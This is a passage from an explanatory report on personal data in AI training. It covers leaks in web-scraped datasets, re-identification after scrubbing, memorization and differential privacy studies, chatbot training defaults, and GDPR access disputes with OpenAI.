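The true number could be several times higher. Many of the other 637 résumés may belong to real people who have no public profile, and the keyword search would have missed résumés that use other words. Two thirds of the 168 gave a postal address. Some also listed government ID numbers, the birth dates of the person's children or the phone numbers of former managers, who had probably never seen the document.

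CommonPool's main privacy safeguard was a program that detects faces so that the download script can blur them. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images, checked by hand the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face, and confirmed that 854 showed real people. That rate implies that the safeguard missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the whole dataset. Most of the faces were tiny and might be hard to recognise, but some were clear portraits. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off.

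Blurring would not have solved the larger problem, because much of the personal information was text. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed. Some image files contained the camera owner's name and the exact coordinates where the photograph was taken. A filter that checks only web text would also miss the résumés, because they are images. To find them, developers would have to extract the text from billions of images and search it with detectors that make the errors described above.

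### Identification from context

A detector that found every name and number would still miss the forum post about the village dentist. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no one can write a specification for removing private information from free text, because the same words may be private in one setting and harmless in another. A very cautious filter might remove almost everything. The paper accepts that removal can reduce the risk, but by an unknown amount.

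Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tried to measure what remains. They took short patient profiles from questions in US medical licensing exams and removed personal details with several tools, including a commercial one from Microsoft's Azure. They then simulated someone who already knows a little about a patient:

1. A language model split each original profile into single facts.
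2. The simulated attacker received three of these facts, reworded, much as a neighbour might know about a lost job or a weekly habit.
3. Search software compared the three facts with all the cleaned profiles and picked the one that matched most of them.
4. A language model judged how much of the original profile the chosen one revealed.

After the Azure tool cleaned the data, 74% of the original information could still be inferred. When a model trained on the original profiles generated entirely new ones, 48% could still be inferred from those.

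The 74% is a share of the information, not the share of patients the attacker identified. A tool that removes names is supposed to leave symptoms in place, since a medical profile would be useless without them. The patients were characters in exam questions, and the attacker started with facts taken from their profiles, which makes matching easier than it would be with gossip or social media posts. But the experiment shows a problem that better detection can't fix. The facts that make a medical record worth training on also let a neighbour recognise the patient and learn the rest.

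Xin and colleagues assume that the attacker can search the cleaned dataset. This assumption fits datasets that anyone can download, like CommonPool. Most people can only query a model trained on the data, and the evidence on what they could learn is more mixed.

### What models still reveal

Removing some people's details from training data can change how well a model memorizes other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained models on data containing different personal details and compared what each model could reproduce. Adding some people's details increased memorization of others' by up to about 7.5 times. Removing details could also cause the new model to memorize details that the earlier one had not. Up to a third of the observed memorization appeared only after the model was later trained on similar-looking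 details.

These are the largest effects in particular experiments, and they may be smaller in other models. Even so, if a developer deletes one person's email address on request and trains a new model, someone else's address may become easier to extract. Automatic filters could have a similar effect, because they remove most personal details but leave some.

Other researchers think that the whole risk has been exaggerated. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks are guesses. If a prompt mentions Maria Lopez and the model completes her email address as maria.lopez@gmail.com, it may simply know how people choose email addresses. To separate guessing from memory, they measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

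$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

Here *s* is the personal detail and *p* is the prompt. If *s* is a ten-digit phone number and the prompt contains a fax number that differs only in the last digit, *c* is 0.9.

The researchers tested three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. The largest reproduced about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. The prompt's average overlap with the email address was 0.90 when the model got the address right and 0.50 when it got it wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers excluded prompts with an overlap of 0.5 or more, almost no attempts succeeded in any language. If the prompt contained strong clues, the models could also complete email addresses that had never been in their training data.

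This is a good reason to distrust leak counts that don't control for guessing. Scrubbing would do little to prevent such guesses, because the address doesn't have to be in the training data. However, excluding prompts with strong clues may also exclude some memorized addresses, since an address can be both memorized and easy to guess. Luo and colleagues studied older model families, and only what those models learned in pretraining.

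*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026) tested seven models with passages from English web pages that had originally contained a social media handle, an email address or a phone number. The model that leaked most, GPT-J 6B, reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. The researchers then translated the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Depending on the model and language, the translations yielded up to 91.4% as many handles as the English originals, up to 69.2% as many email addresses and up to 28.6% as many phone numbers. These percentages were far higher for models trained on many languages than for mainly English ones. A web search for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably learned the details from English text.

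The study doesn't measure overlap as Luo and colleagues do, so some of these successes may be guesses too, especially the handles, which often resemble names. But rewording the English passages cut the number of leaked handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of what it had been. A reworded passage would normally keep the person's name, so a model only guessing from the name should have done almost as well. The drop suggests that the models remembered at least some of the passages. It also means that someone who doesn't know the original wording would recover much less.

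The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned models on them. This let them ask the original models the same questions to account for lucky guesses. Given a patient's name and fifty tries, the original version of one model produced the right email address for 7.9% of patients, and the fine-tuned version did so for 15.9%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could access only through its public interface, the rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2% after fine-tuning. The models almost never produced the right date of birth.

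Fifty tries is generous, and an attacker would still have to work out which answer was right. With five tries, the fine-tuned version of the first model produced 4.6% of the addresses. Results also vary more on real text than on invented text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made every type of personal detail easier to extract in a synthetic dataset, but in real-world data it sometimes made dates and postcodes harder to extract, while names remained a risk.

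### What scrubbing costs

Ai2 found no loss of performance when it removed personal details from Dolma, but the filter changed very few documents. The loss can be much larger when a large share of the training examples contain personal details and the model later has to work with them.

Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed their medical and legal conversations with Presidio and fine-tuned models on the result. General measures of quality fell only slightly. They then tested requests that require personal details, such as editing a letter that contains a patient's name or answering a question from a hospital's records. A model fine-tuned on the original conversations gave a usable reply every time. The model fine-tuned on scrubbed conversations did so for 64.3% of the medical requests and 84.8% of the legal ones. In the rest, it wrote a marker such as PERSON instead of the name, even though the name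 was in its input.

The model had learned from the scrubbed examples that replies contain markers. Replacing details with invented names and dates might avoid this failure. The measure may also overstate both models' performance, because any reply without markers counted as usable, even if its details were wrong.

The scrubbing was also inaccurate. Presidio missed nearly half of the location mentions, sometimes mistook a law firm's name for a person's, and masked some medication quantities because it mistook them for dates of birth. Medical training text scrubbed this way lacks some dose information but still shows where many of the patients live.

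False alarms are a problem in code too. OpenAI's filter found 96.5% of the secrets in a collection of code files, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were harmless.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, so it doesn't depend on finding the personal details first. Formally, a training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible resulting models,

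$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The limit applies whatever the record contains, so the forum post about the dentist gets the same protection as a page with a phone number.

The usual method changes how the training program adjusts the model. Normally, the program works out how each example in a batch would change the parameters, and applies the average of these changes, called gradients. The private version first shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set size *C*, so that no example can have an unusually large effect. It then adds random noise:

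$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

*B* is the number of examples in the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient for one of them and σ sets the amount of noise. The model can still learn patterns that occur in thousands of examples, but the noise mostly hides a detail that occurs in only one.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, using the same mixture of data as for its earlier Gemma 2 models. The model's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in ten billion. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, including a given record in the training data can raise the chance of an outcome from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million.

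The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, rather than people. The nurse's résumé would probably fit in one sequence. If her phone number also appears in four others, the guarantee for all five allows a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The actual leakage could be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out leakage that large.

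The noise also makes models less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores give the average percentage of the claims in a model's answers that are factually supported:

| Questions about | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
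|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Topics from pretraining data | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did no better on science than a model six years older. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is from a later generation than the Gemma 2 models whose data VaultGemma used. Xin and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they used differential privacy to generate new medical profiles. A model answered the exam questions less accurately with the generated profiles than with no profile.

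Developers could reduce this burden somewhat by using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can mislead people, since the guarantee doesn't cover the much larger body of text used in pretraining. Even when differential privacy covers all of training, every résumé and phone number in the dataset stays in the developer's files. Differential privacy also works best when each person's details appear only once, so developers who use it still have good reason to remove duplicates and scrub phone numbers that recur across pages.

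## Keeping users' own data out of training

A filter's mistakes matter less if a conversation never enters the training data. Many people therefore think users should decide whether a developer may train on what they type. A company can honour this choice more easily than a stranger's wish to exclude a web page, because it knows which account each conversation came from.

People who share this view disagree about whether the rule should be opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in rule lets a company train on a user's conversations only after she agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it do so until she objects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people "should always be able to opt out". King and colleagues want lawmakers to go further and require developers to ask first.

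### Who should have to act

OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic gave similar reasons when it began training on consumer chats in 2025, and added that the data would help it detect scams without flagging harmless conversations. These are good reasons to want the data, but they don't explain why a company should assume that users who haven't objected have agreed.

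Microsoft has come closer to defending the default itself. King and colleagues quote its explanation that more diverse conversations help a model serve regional languages and cultures. People who opt in probably differ from those who don't, so a model trained only on volunteers' chats might serve everyone else worse. Mike Minton, chief product officer of the streaming site Twitch, was blunter when asked about the default in August 2026, after Twitch had enrolled all its creators in AI training. He said, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in" (Levine 2026, *Twitch AI Lawsuit*).

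King and colleagues reply that most people never change a default, especially one that governs something they can't see on the screen, so the company's choice decides the matter for most users. They also object to the label on ChatGPT's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing look selfish. They add that developers usually leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees. They describe this as privacy for paying customers, but individuals who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro get the same default as free users, so the divide is more accurately between organisations and individuals. A hospital group buying thousands of accounts can refuse to sign a contract that allows training, while a nurse with her own subscription can't negotiate the terms.

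But if people rarely change defaults, Minton's prediction doesn't show that creators object to training, and a low opt-out rate wouldn't show that they agree. Requiring each user to choose, with neither answer preselected, would give better evidence of what people want. The help pages that explain OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's settings don't include the share of users who switch training off.

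Google uses both opt-in and opt-out rules in Gemini. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google trains on recordings of spoken conversations only if the user consents by turning that on. It trains on transcripts of the same conversations while a general setting called Keep activity is on. So Google can run an opt-in system, at least for recordings, and its choice not to use one for text is a commercial or technical judgement about how much data it needs.

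### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among large US developers because its policy was to train on a consumer's conversations with Claude only if the consumer had "explicitly opted in". Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, announced that the company would ask every user on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow this training. Existing users would eventually have to choose in order to keep using Claude.

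The design of Anthropic's question made it easier to agree to training than to refuse. ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, "Help improve Claude", already set to on. Users who clicked "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to training. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues and Wheeler classify it as a move to opt-out. Anthropic did at least ask its users, which Twitch did not. But a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, so in Europe a developer with a preset switch needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interests. People have a right to object to processing on that basis, and an opt-out switch is one way for them to do so.

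Wheeler's date for the change, 25 September, comes from a note written the day after the announcement. Anthropic's own log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, records the date as 28 September, later postponed to 8 October.

The new terms cover only new or resumed chats. A user who reopens an old conversation about her divorce to ask one more question may make the whole conversation available for training, because Anthropic's definition of the data it may use includes "the entire related conversation". If she allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years.

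### One conversation, step by step

Suppose the nurse with the online résumé asks a chatbot how to deal with a colleague, Daniel, who has twice come to work drunk. The companies publish rules for such conversations but say little about the software that applies them, so some of the steps below are inferences from the rules.

The system first has to check whether she allows training. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations, which suggests that each chat needs a tag recording the setting at the time. If she turns training off in May, the chat about Daniel from March may still be available for training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that after she opts out, the company will also stop using her stored chats in future training runs, so the system has to check her current setting before each run. Google's switch covers only future chats, so she would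 also have to delete the old ones.

She may also need to change more than one setting. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists separate controls for voice and for the extra material that its coding tool Codex can access. If she uses ChatGPT without signing in, her choice applies only in that browser. Google has one main switch for Gemini, but turning it off also keeps new chats out of her history and removes Gemini's access to her email and documents. OpenAI lets users opt out of training and keep their history. All three companies also offer a temporary or incognito chat, which they exclude from training regardless of the main setting.

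Sending feedback can override the setting. If the nurse gets bad advice and clicks the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even though she has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception and says that the company stores such conversations for up to five years. Google collects more, since her feedback can include the last 24 hours of her chats and any files in them. A complaint about the advice on Daniel might therefore also send Google that morning's questions about her own test results.

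A safety system can also trigger an exception without any action from the user. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as a possible breach of its rules, the company may train its safety team's models on it. The software makes mistakes, and it might wrongly flag a question about a drunk nurse with access to medication. OpenAI has a narrower exception for sensitive cybersecurity work under its Trusted Access programme. It may train on those sessions to strengthen safeguards against misuse, even if the user has turned training off.

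If the chat remains eligible, the company may select it and remove some identifying information. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that Anthropic separates each chat from the user's ID and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. But removing the account number leaves Daniel's name, the ward and the drinking in the text, and the filters may miss them.

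Separating a chat from its author also makes it harder to withdraw. Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, because the chats are no longer connected to the user's account. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the user or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic promises both to unlink chats from users and to stop using old chats if the user later opts out. It might do this by drawing a fresh copy from the user's account for each training run, or by keeping a code that connects the separated copy to the user. Anthropic doesn't explain which in its help pages. The difference matters in Europe, where a copy that the company can reconnect to a person is still personal data.

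Next, people may read the conversation. Google's reviewers judge whether answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one person. Even when a user has opted out of training, both OpenAI and Google allow people to read chats to investigate abuse.

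The selected chats then join the post-training data, and opting out after this point is too late to remove them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a user's data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

Switching off training at OpenAI doesn't delete any user data, and a court can order a company to keep chats that users have deleted. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven years.

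Daniel has no say in any of these choices because the setting belongs to the nurse's account, and he may never learn that she named him and described his drinking to a chatbot. Google asks users to "respect others' rights" and Anthropic encourages them not to process personal data with its products, but this leaves his privacy up to the nurse. Anthropic has a procedure for requests about personal data in its training material, but Daniel would need some reason to suspect that his data was there before he used it. An opt-in default would protect him if the nurse did nothing, but if she agreed to training, her consent would also cover what she wrote about him.

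### The current terms

The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google below are based on those companies' own help pages, including Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for business customers and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google's terms for organisations come from its Workspace privacy page and a Google page on work and school accounts. The rows for Meta and Microsoft are based on the policies that King and colleagues read in May 2025, and either company may have changed its terms since.

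| Accounts | Trains on chats by default? | Main exceptions | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal | Yes | After an opt-out: rated conversations and Trusted Access sessions | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, business | No | Data the organisation chooses to share | Depends on the organisation's settings |
| Anthropic, personal | Yes, with a switch shown to users | After an opt-out: rated and safety-flagged conversations | Up to 5 years for training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
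| Anthropic, business | No | Rated conversations and data the organisation chooses to share | 30 days for most software access; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| Google, personal | Yes | After an opt-out: feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours after an opt-out; up to 3 years if reviewed |
| Google, business | No | Data used with permission | The organisation's administrator decides |
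| Meta, personal (2025) | Yes | No clear way to opt out | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft, personal (2025) | Yes | Leaves out uploaded files and signed-in users under 18 | Deletes chats periodically |

The business terms have exceptions. An employee who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude can release a conversation that her employer's contract would otherwise keep out of training, though Anthropic lets the employer disable those buttons. Organisations can also volunteer their coding sessions, according to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*.

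Under another exception in Google's personal terms, the Keep activity setting doesn't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. As with the post about the village dentist, removing names may not be enough to hide who someone is, so privacy depends largely on what Google does to the text.

### What six developers disclose

Few users could compile such a table themselves. King and colleagues needed 28 documents to describe the practices of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other policies and help pages. They also opened new accounts with each chatbot and collected whatever the company showed a new user. They then coded the documents by hand, using categories taken mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each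 person's work.

They found that the main policies often left out important facts. For OpenAI alone they had to read six documents. Companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the help pages, where many of the details are. The main policies change often. Anthropic's log lists seven revisions of its policy between December 2024 and July 2026, most of them minor.

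Only Microsoft said that it removed details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. The companies also differed on children. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 without saying whether they treated teenagers' data differently, and the researchers concluded that these companies probably trained on it. Meta and Microsoft could also use data from their other products, which at Meta included posts and photographs but not private messages.

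The finding that all six companies train on chats is less firm for Amazon, because it relies on a notice in the company's chatbot. Amazon's policies didn't mention such training. The paper's text says that Google offered no clear way to opt out, but its summary table says that it did. Google's current notice does describe a way. The study shows what companies disclosed, not what they did, so it can't distinguish a company that removed every name from its chats without saying so from one that removed none.

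### Disputes in court

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, and took into account that users could opt out by objecting or making their posts private. It ruled in urgent proceedings, after only a summary examination. Its reasoning also depended on the posts being public, so the ruling offers much weaker support for training on private chatbot conversations.

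Several American suits concern what companies told their users. In 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of many people in the same position. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI now says on its help page that contractors may read chats, and it tells users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. If the case goes ahead, the outcome may depend largely on whether users could reasonably have been expected to know, when they typed their chats, that contractors might read them.

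In another proposed class action from 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took "vast amounts of highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. OpenAI now lets parents control the training setting on a teenager's account if it is linked to their own, but this doesn't help teenagers whose parents don't know about the account. The allegations in both suits are unproven.

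On 12 August 2026, Twitch added a setting that lets creators keep their streams, chats and channel pages out of AI training by its owner, Amazon. Twitch had switched training on for everyone and sent no email about it. Warren Pandiscia, a streamer from Connecticut, sued both companies eight days later. He alleges that Amazon had been using Twitch content since 2024 at the latest, about two years before anyone could refuse, and that this broke the companies' agreements with creators and California's unfair competition law.

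Levine reports that the complaint relies partly on Minton's own remarks. He reportedly answered "Yeah, for sure" when asked in 2024 whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI, but described the work as prototyping. In 2026, he said he didn't know whether Amazon had already used creators' content. Neither company had answered the complaint by 27 August 2026, and the court had not approved a class. If Pandiscia is right about the dates, the new switch came too late to keep two years of streams out of training.

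### Why many users don't believe the promise

Some users doubt a company even when its promise is clear. *The AI trust crisis* (Willison, 2023) describes an early case. The file-storage service Dropbox had added features that sent a file to OpenAI when a user asked for a summary. Text beside the "third-party AI" switch in its settings promised that OpenAI would never train on the data. The switch was on in Willison's account, though he had never turned it on. Many customers concluded that OpenAI was training on their private files, and Dropbox's denials didn't persuade them.

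Willison compared this to the belief that Facebook listens to people through their phones. People who hold that belief have usually seen an advertisement for something they had just talked about, and that experience convinces them more than any technical argument. With AI, he argued, people have no experience to go on, because developers keep their training data secret. He thought the disbelief was harmful because it can put people off useful tools and because, if everyone assumes that companies lie, a company that does lie may face no consequences. He proposed that developers explain in detail how they train their models.

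Ben Werdmuller, in a reply also titled *The AI trust crisis*, agrees that the distrust exists but calls it "well-earned", because developers built their models from vast amounts of scraped data, some of which they would ordinarily have had to license. If he is right, better explanations won't be enough, because people are judging the companies by what they have done.

Later events support both explanations. Anthropic's change in 2025 broke no promise about old chats, which stay out of training unless the user resumes them. But people who had chosen Claude because it didn't train on conversations by default learned that the company could change that policy. Minton's answer about Amazon suggests that secrecy within a company can leave even a senior executive unable to tell users what happened to their data.

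The comparison with Facebook also shows why a promise about training is harder to check. A phone that secretly recorded its owner would have to send the data somewhere, and researchers can monitor what a phone sends. A chatbot user deliberately sends her conversation to the company. Outsiders can't see what the company's computers then do with it, and the chatbot gives her the same answers whether or not the chat later goes into a training set. This also makes it hard for an honest company to answer accusations that it trained on users' data, as LinkedIn found when a customer sued it in 2025 over private messages.

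Willison and Werdmuller both saw promise in models that run on the user's own computer. If the nurse asks such a model about Daniel, and the software sends nothing out, the developer can't train on the chat and she doesn't have to trust a setting. She would usually have to accept a less capable model, and running it locally wouldn't keep the résumé she put online in 2016 out of training data.

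## The view that each person is owed an answer

If the nurse wants a developer to correct or delete the résumé she put online, she first has to find out which developers have it. Some privacy lawyers and campaigners therefore argue that a developer owes an individual answer to anyone who asks whether it has used their data. European law already gives people a right to such an answer, and several have tried to use it against OpenAI.

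### Why people need an answer first

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to correct false information about them, to erase their data in some circumstances, and to stop processing their data on the basis of legitimate interests. Someone who doesn't know that a developer holds her data has no reason to ask for any of this. Suppose a forum post in a training set falsely accuses the nurse of stealing medication. If she has never seen the post, she can't ask the developer to correct it or show a regulator that the developer used it. The GDPR's preamble therefore describes access as a way for people to learn about the processing of their data and to verify that it is lawful.

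The argument is weaker for the right to object, because a person can tell a developer to leave her email address out of training without knowing whether the developer has it. OpenAI has accepted at least one such objection, but a person can list only the details she knows about.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 15 gives a person the right to learn from a controller whether it is processing data about her. If it is, she can get a copy of the data and details of the processing, including its purpose, who receives the data, how long the controller will keep them and any available information about their source. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023) cites a January 2023 ruling by the EU's top court that a controller must normally name the actual recipients, not just their categories. The controller usually has one month to reply, and the person doesn't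 have to give a reason for asking.

A bank can answer such a request by looking up the customer's account, but a training set isn't organized by person. A page about the nurse may sit between a recipe and a football report.

Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify the people in its data doesn't have to gather more personal data just to answer their requests. If it can demonstrate that it can't identify the person asking, it no longer has to give her access unless she supplies additional information that lets it find her. Under Article 12(2), the controller may refuse only if it demonstrates that it can't identify her.

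For example, if the nurse has a common name that appears on 40,000 pages, the developer could probably show that it can't tell which pages are about her. If she then sends the address of her old website, the hospitals that employed her and the year she qualified, the developer has to look again. Such details can be enough, since Hong and colleagues needed only three matching facts to confirm that a résumé in CommonPool belonged to a real person.

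### The Dutch complaint

On 17 June 2023, someone who later complained to the Dutch data protection authority sent OpenAI a request for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model. They also asked for OpenAI's legal basis for using the data, what categories of their data it processed, who had supplied and received the data, and whether OpenAI was making automated decisions about them.

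The reply didn't satisfy them, and they complained in October 2023. The Dutch authority passed the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which regulates OpenAI's European company. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which became public in August 2026, describes what followed.

The Commission wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024. Three weeks later, OpenAI sent the complainant a copy of the personal data it held, with information about categories, recipients, storage and training. It said it trains on publicly available information from the internet. The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI didn't make their data easy to access. They also objected to OpenAI training on their data, including what people could find about them through search engines.

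In its reply of 4 November, OpenAI said that its training data are unstructured and don't link information to particular identities. It said it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding data about a specific person. It can search for a verified detail, such as an email address, but that wouldn't find everything about someone. It had searched for the complainant's verified email address and found no instances. It promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

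The Commission concluded that OpenAI had now provided the requested data. It asked the complainant to respond by a set date if they disagreed, and heard nothing more. Irish law then allowed it to treat the complaint as withdrawn, and it closed the file in May 2025.

### What one email address can show

OpenAI didn't find one string of characters in the data it searched. That is weak evidence that the data contained nothing about the person. The nurse's résumé might give an email address from a hospital she left years ago, or spell out her current one as "jane at example dot com". The post about the village dentist contains no email address.

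The Commission's account also leaves out which datasets OpenAI searched. This matters because OpenAI now masks personal details before training but keeps the unmasked data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A search of only the masked text will miss an email address that was on the original page, though the person's name and employer may still be there. The Commission doesn't describe any check of the search by its own staff, so the result depends on what OpenAI reported.

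However, the search showed that a developer can look for a person's details in its training data without an index of people. OpenAI could presumably have searched for a person's full name next to their employer's name, or for the address of their personal website. Neither search would have found everything, but each would have been a more thorough test than searching for the email address.

The promise about future training has a similar limit. If the only verified detail is an email address, OpenAI could remove it from a page and train on the rest. The promise also leaves existing models unchanged. The account of OpenAI's letters includes no answer to the complainant's questions about the company's legal basis, the names of its suppliers or automated decisions.

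The Commission never ruled on whether a search for one email address satisfies Article 15, so the case sets no precedent. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that the Commission concluded in 2025, 163 ended in amicable resolutions and only six in decisions, according to Mondaq. The campaign group Ekō criticised the practice of settling complaints in May 2026, after the Commission asked a Norwegian who had complained about Meta to consider dropping the matter. In the Dutch case, the complainant may have stayed silent because they were satisfied or because they were exhausted. The Commission defends settlements as a quick way to secure people's rights, and its letter did get results. OpenAI reported its search within six weeks of hearing from the regulator, after the complainant had waited more than a year for a fuller answer.

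### Two complaints without a decision

Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 after ChatGPT produced a biography of him that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers. He asked for a correction and for all the information OpenAI had about him, including data from outside his account. Gawronski, his lawyer, recounts that OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions containing Olejnik's name. In April, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't correct the biography.

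OpenAI also sent Olejnik a document listing the data he could have copies of, such as account details, billing information, chats, uploads and messages to its support staff. The list did not include training data. The only sources the company mentioned were public ones such as the internet and third parties it had vetted. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik writes that after three months of correspondence he still had no comprehensible account of what data OpenAI held about him or how it had obtained them.

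He complained to the Polish authority in August 2023, and it opened an investigation. Newman (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* that in May 2025 the authority's president expected to announce a decision within weeks. Eight months later, Witowski (2026), in *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, asked the president about his most important cases, and he didn't mention a decision. This is weak evidence that the case was still open.

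The other complaint came from noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Fortune (2024) reported that Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him, and that OpenAI had said this was impossible. According to the complaint, OpenAI also failed to disclose which data had led to the false date or where that data came from.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows how long such a complaint can take. noyb filed it in Austria in April 2024. OpenAI sent another reply that June, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible, and in January 2025 the case reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit. It was still pending in late 2025.

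Schrems's question may not have the kind of answer he wanted. A model can make up a date of birth that came from no page in its training data. OpenAI could search the data for his name near the false date, but a match wouldn't prove that the page caused the error. Article 15 entitles people to any available information about where their data came from, and a developer that kept no record of how a model arrived at an output may have none.

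### Google, Meta and X

The Irish regulator has also published settlements with Google and X, but the two closest in date to the Dutch one don't concern training. In the Google case, a user wanted data from a podcast service that was closing. In the X case, someone wanted the platform to remove posts about them from when they were a minor.

The regulator has instead examined these companies' training through inquiries of its own. One concerns Google's duty to assess the privacy risks of an AI model before training it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Data Protection Commission announced another in 2025, on whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. Such inquiries can settle whether a whole practice is lawful without any user having to prove that a particular post was in the data. But a user wouldn't learn from a ruling against X which of her posts the company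 had used to train Grok.

With Meta, the Data Protection Commission focused on the right to object. According to its *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta notified users, gave them more time to respond and made its objection form easier to use before it began training on 27 May 2025. Meta can notify Facebook and Instagram users this way, but not people without accounts who appear in someone else's public posts.

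### What developers ask people to supply

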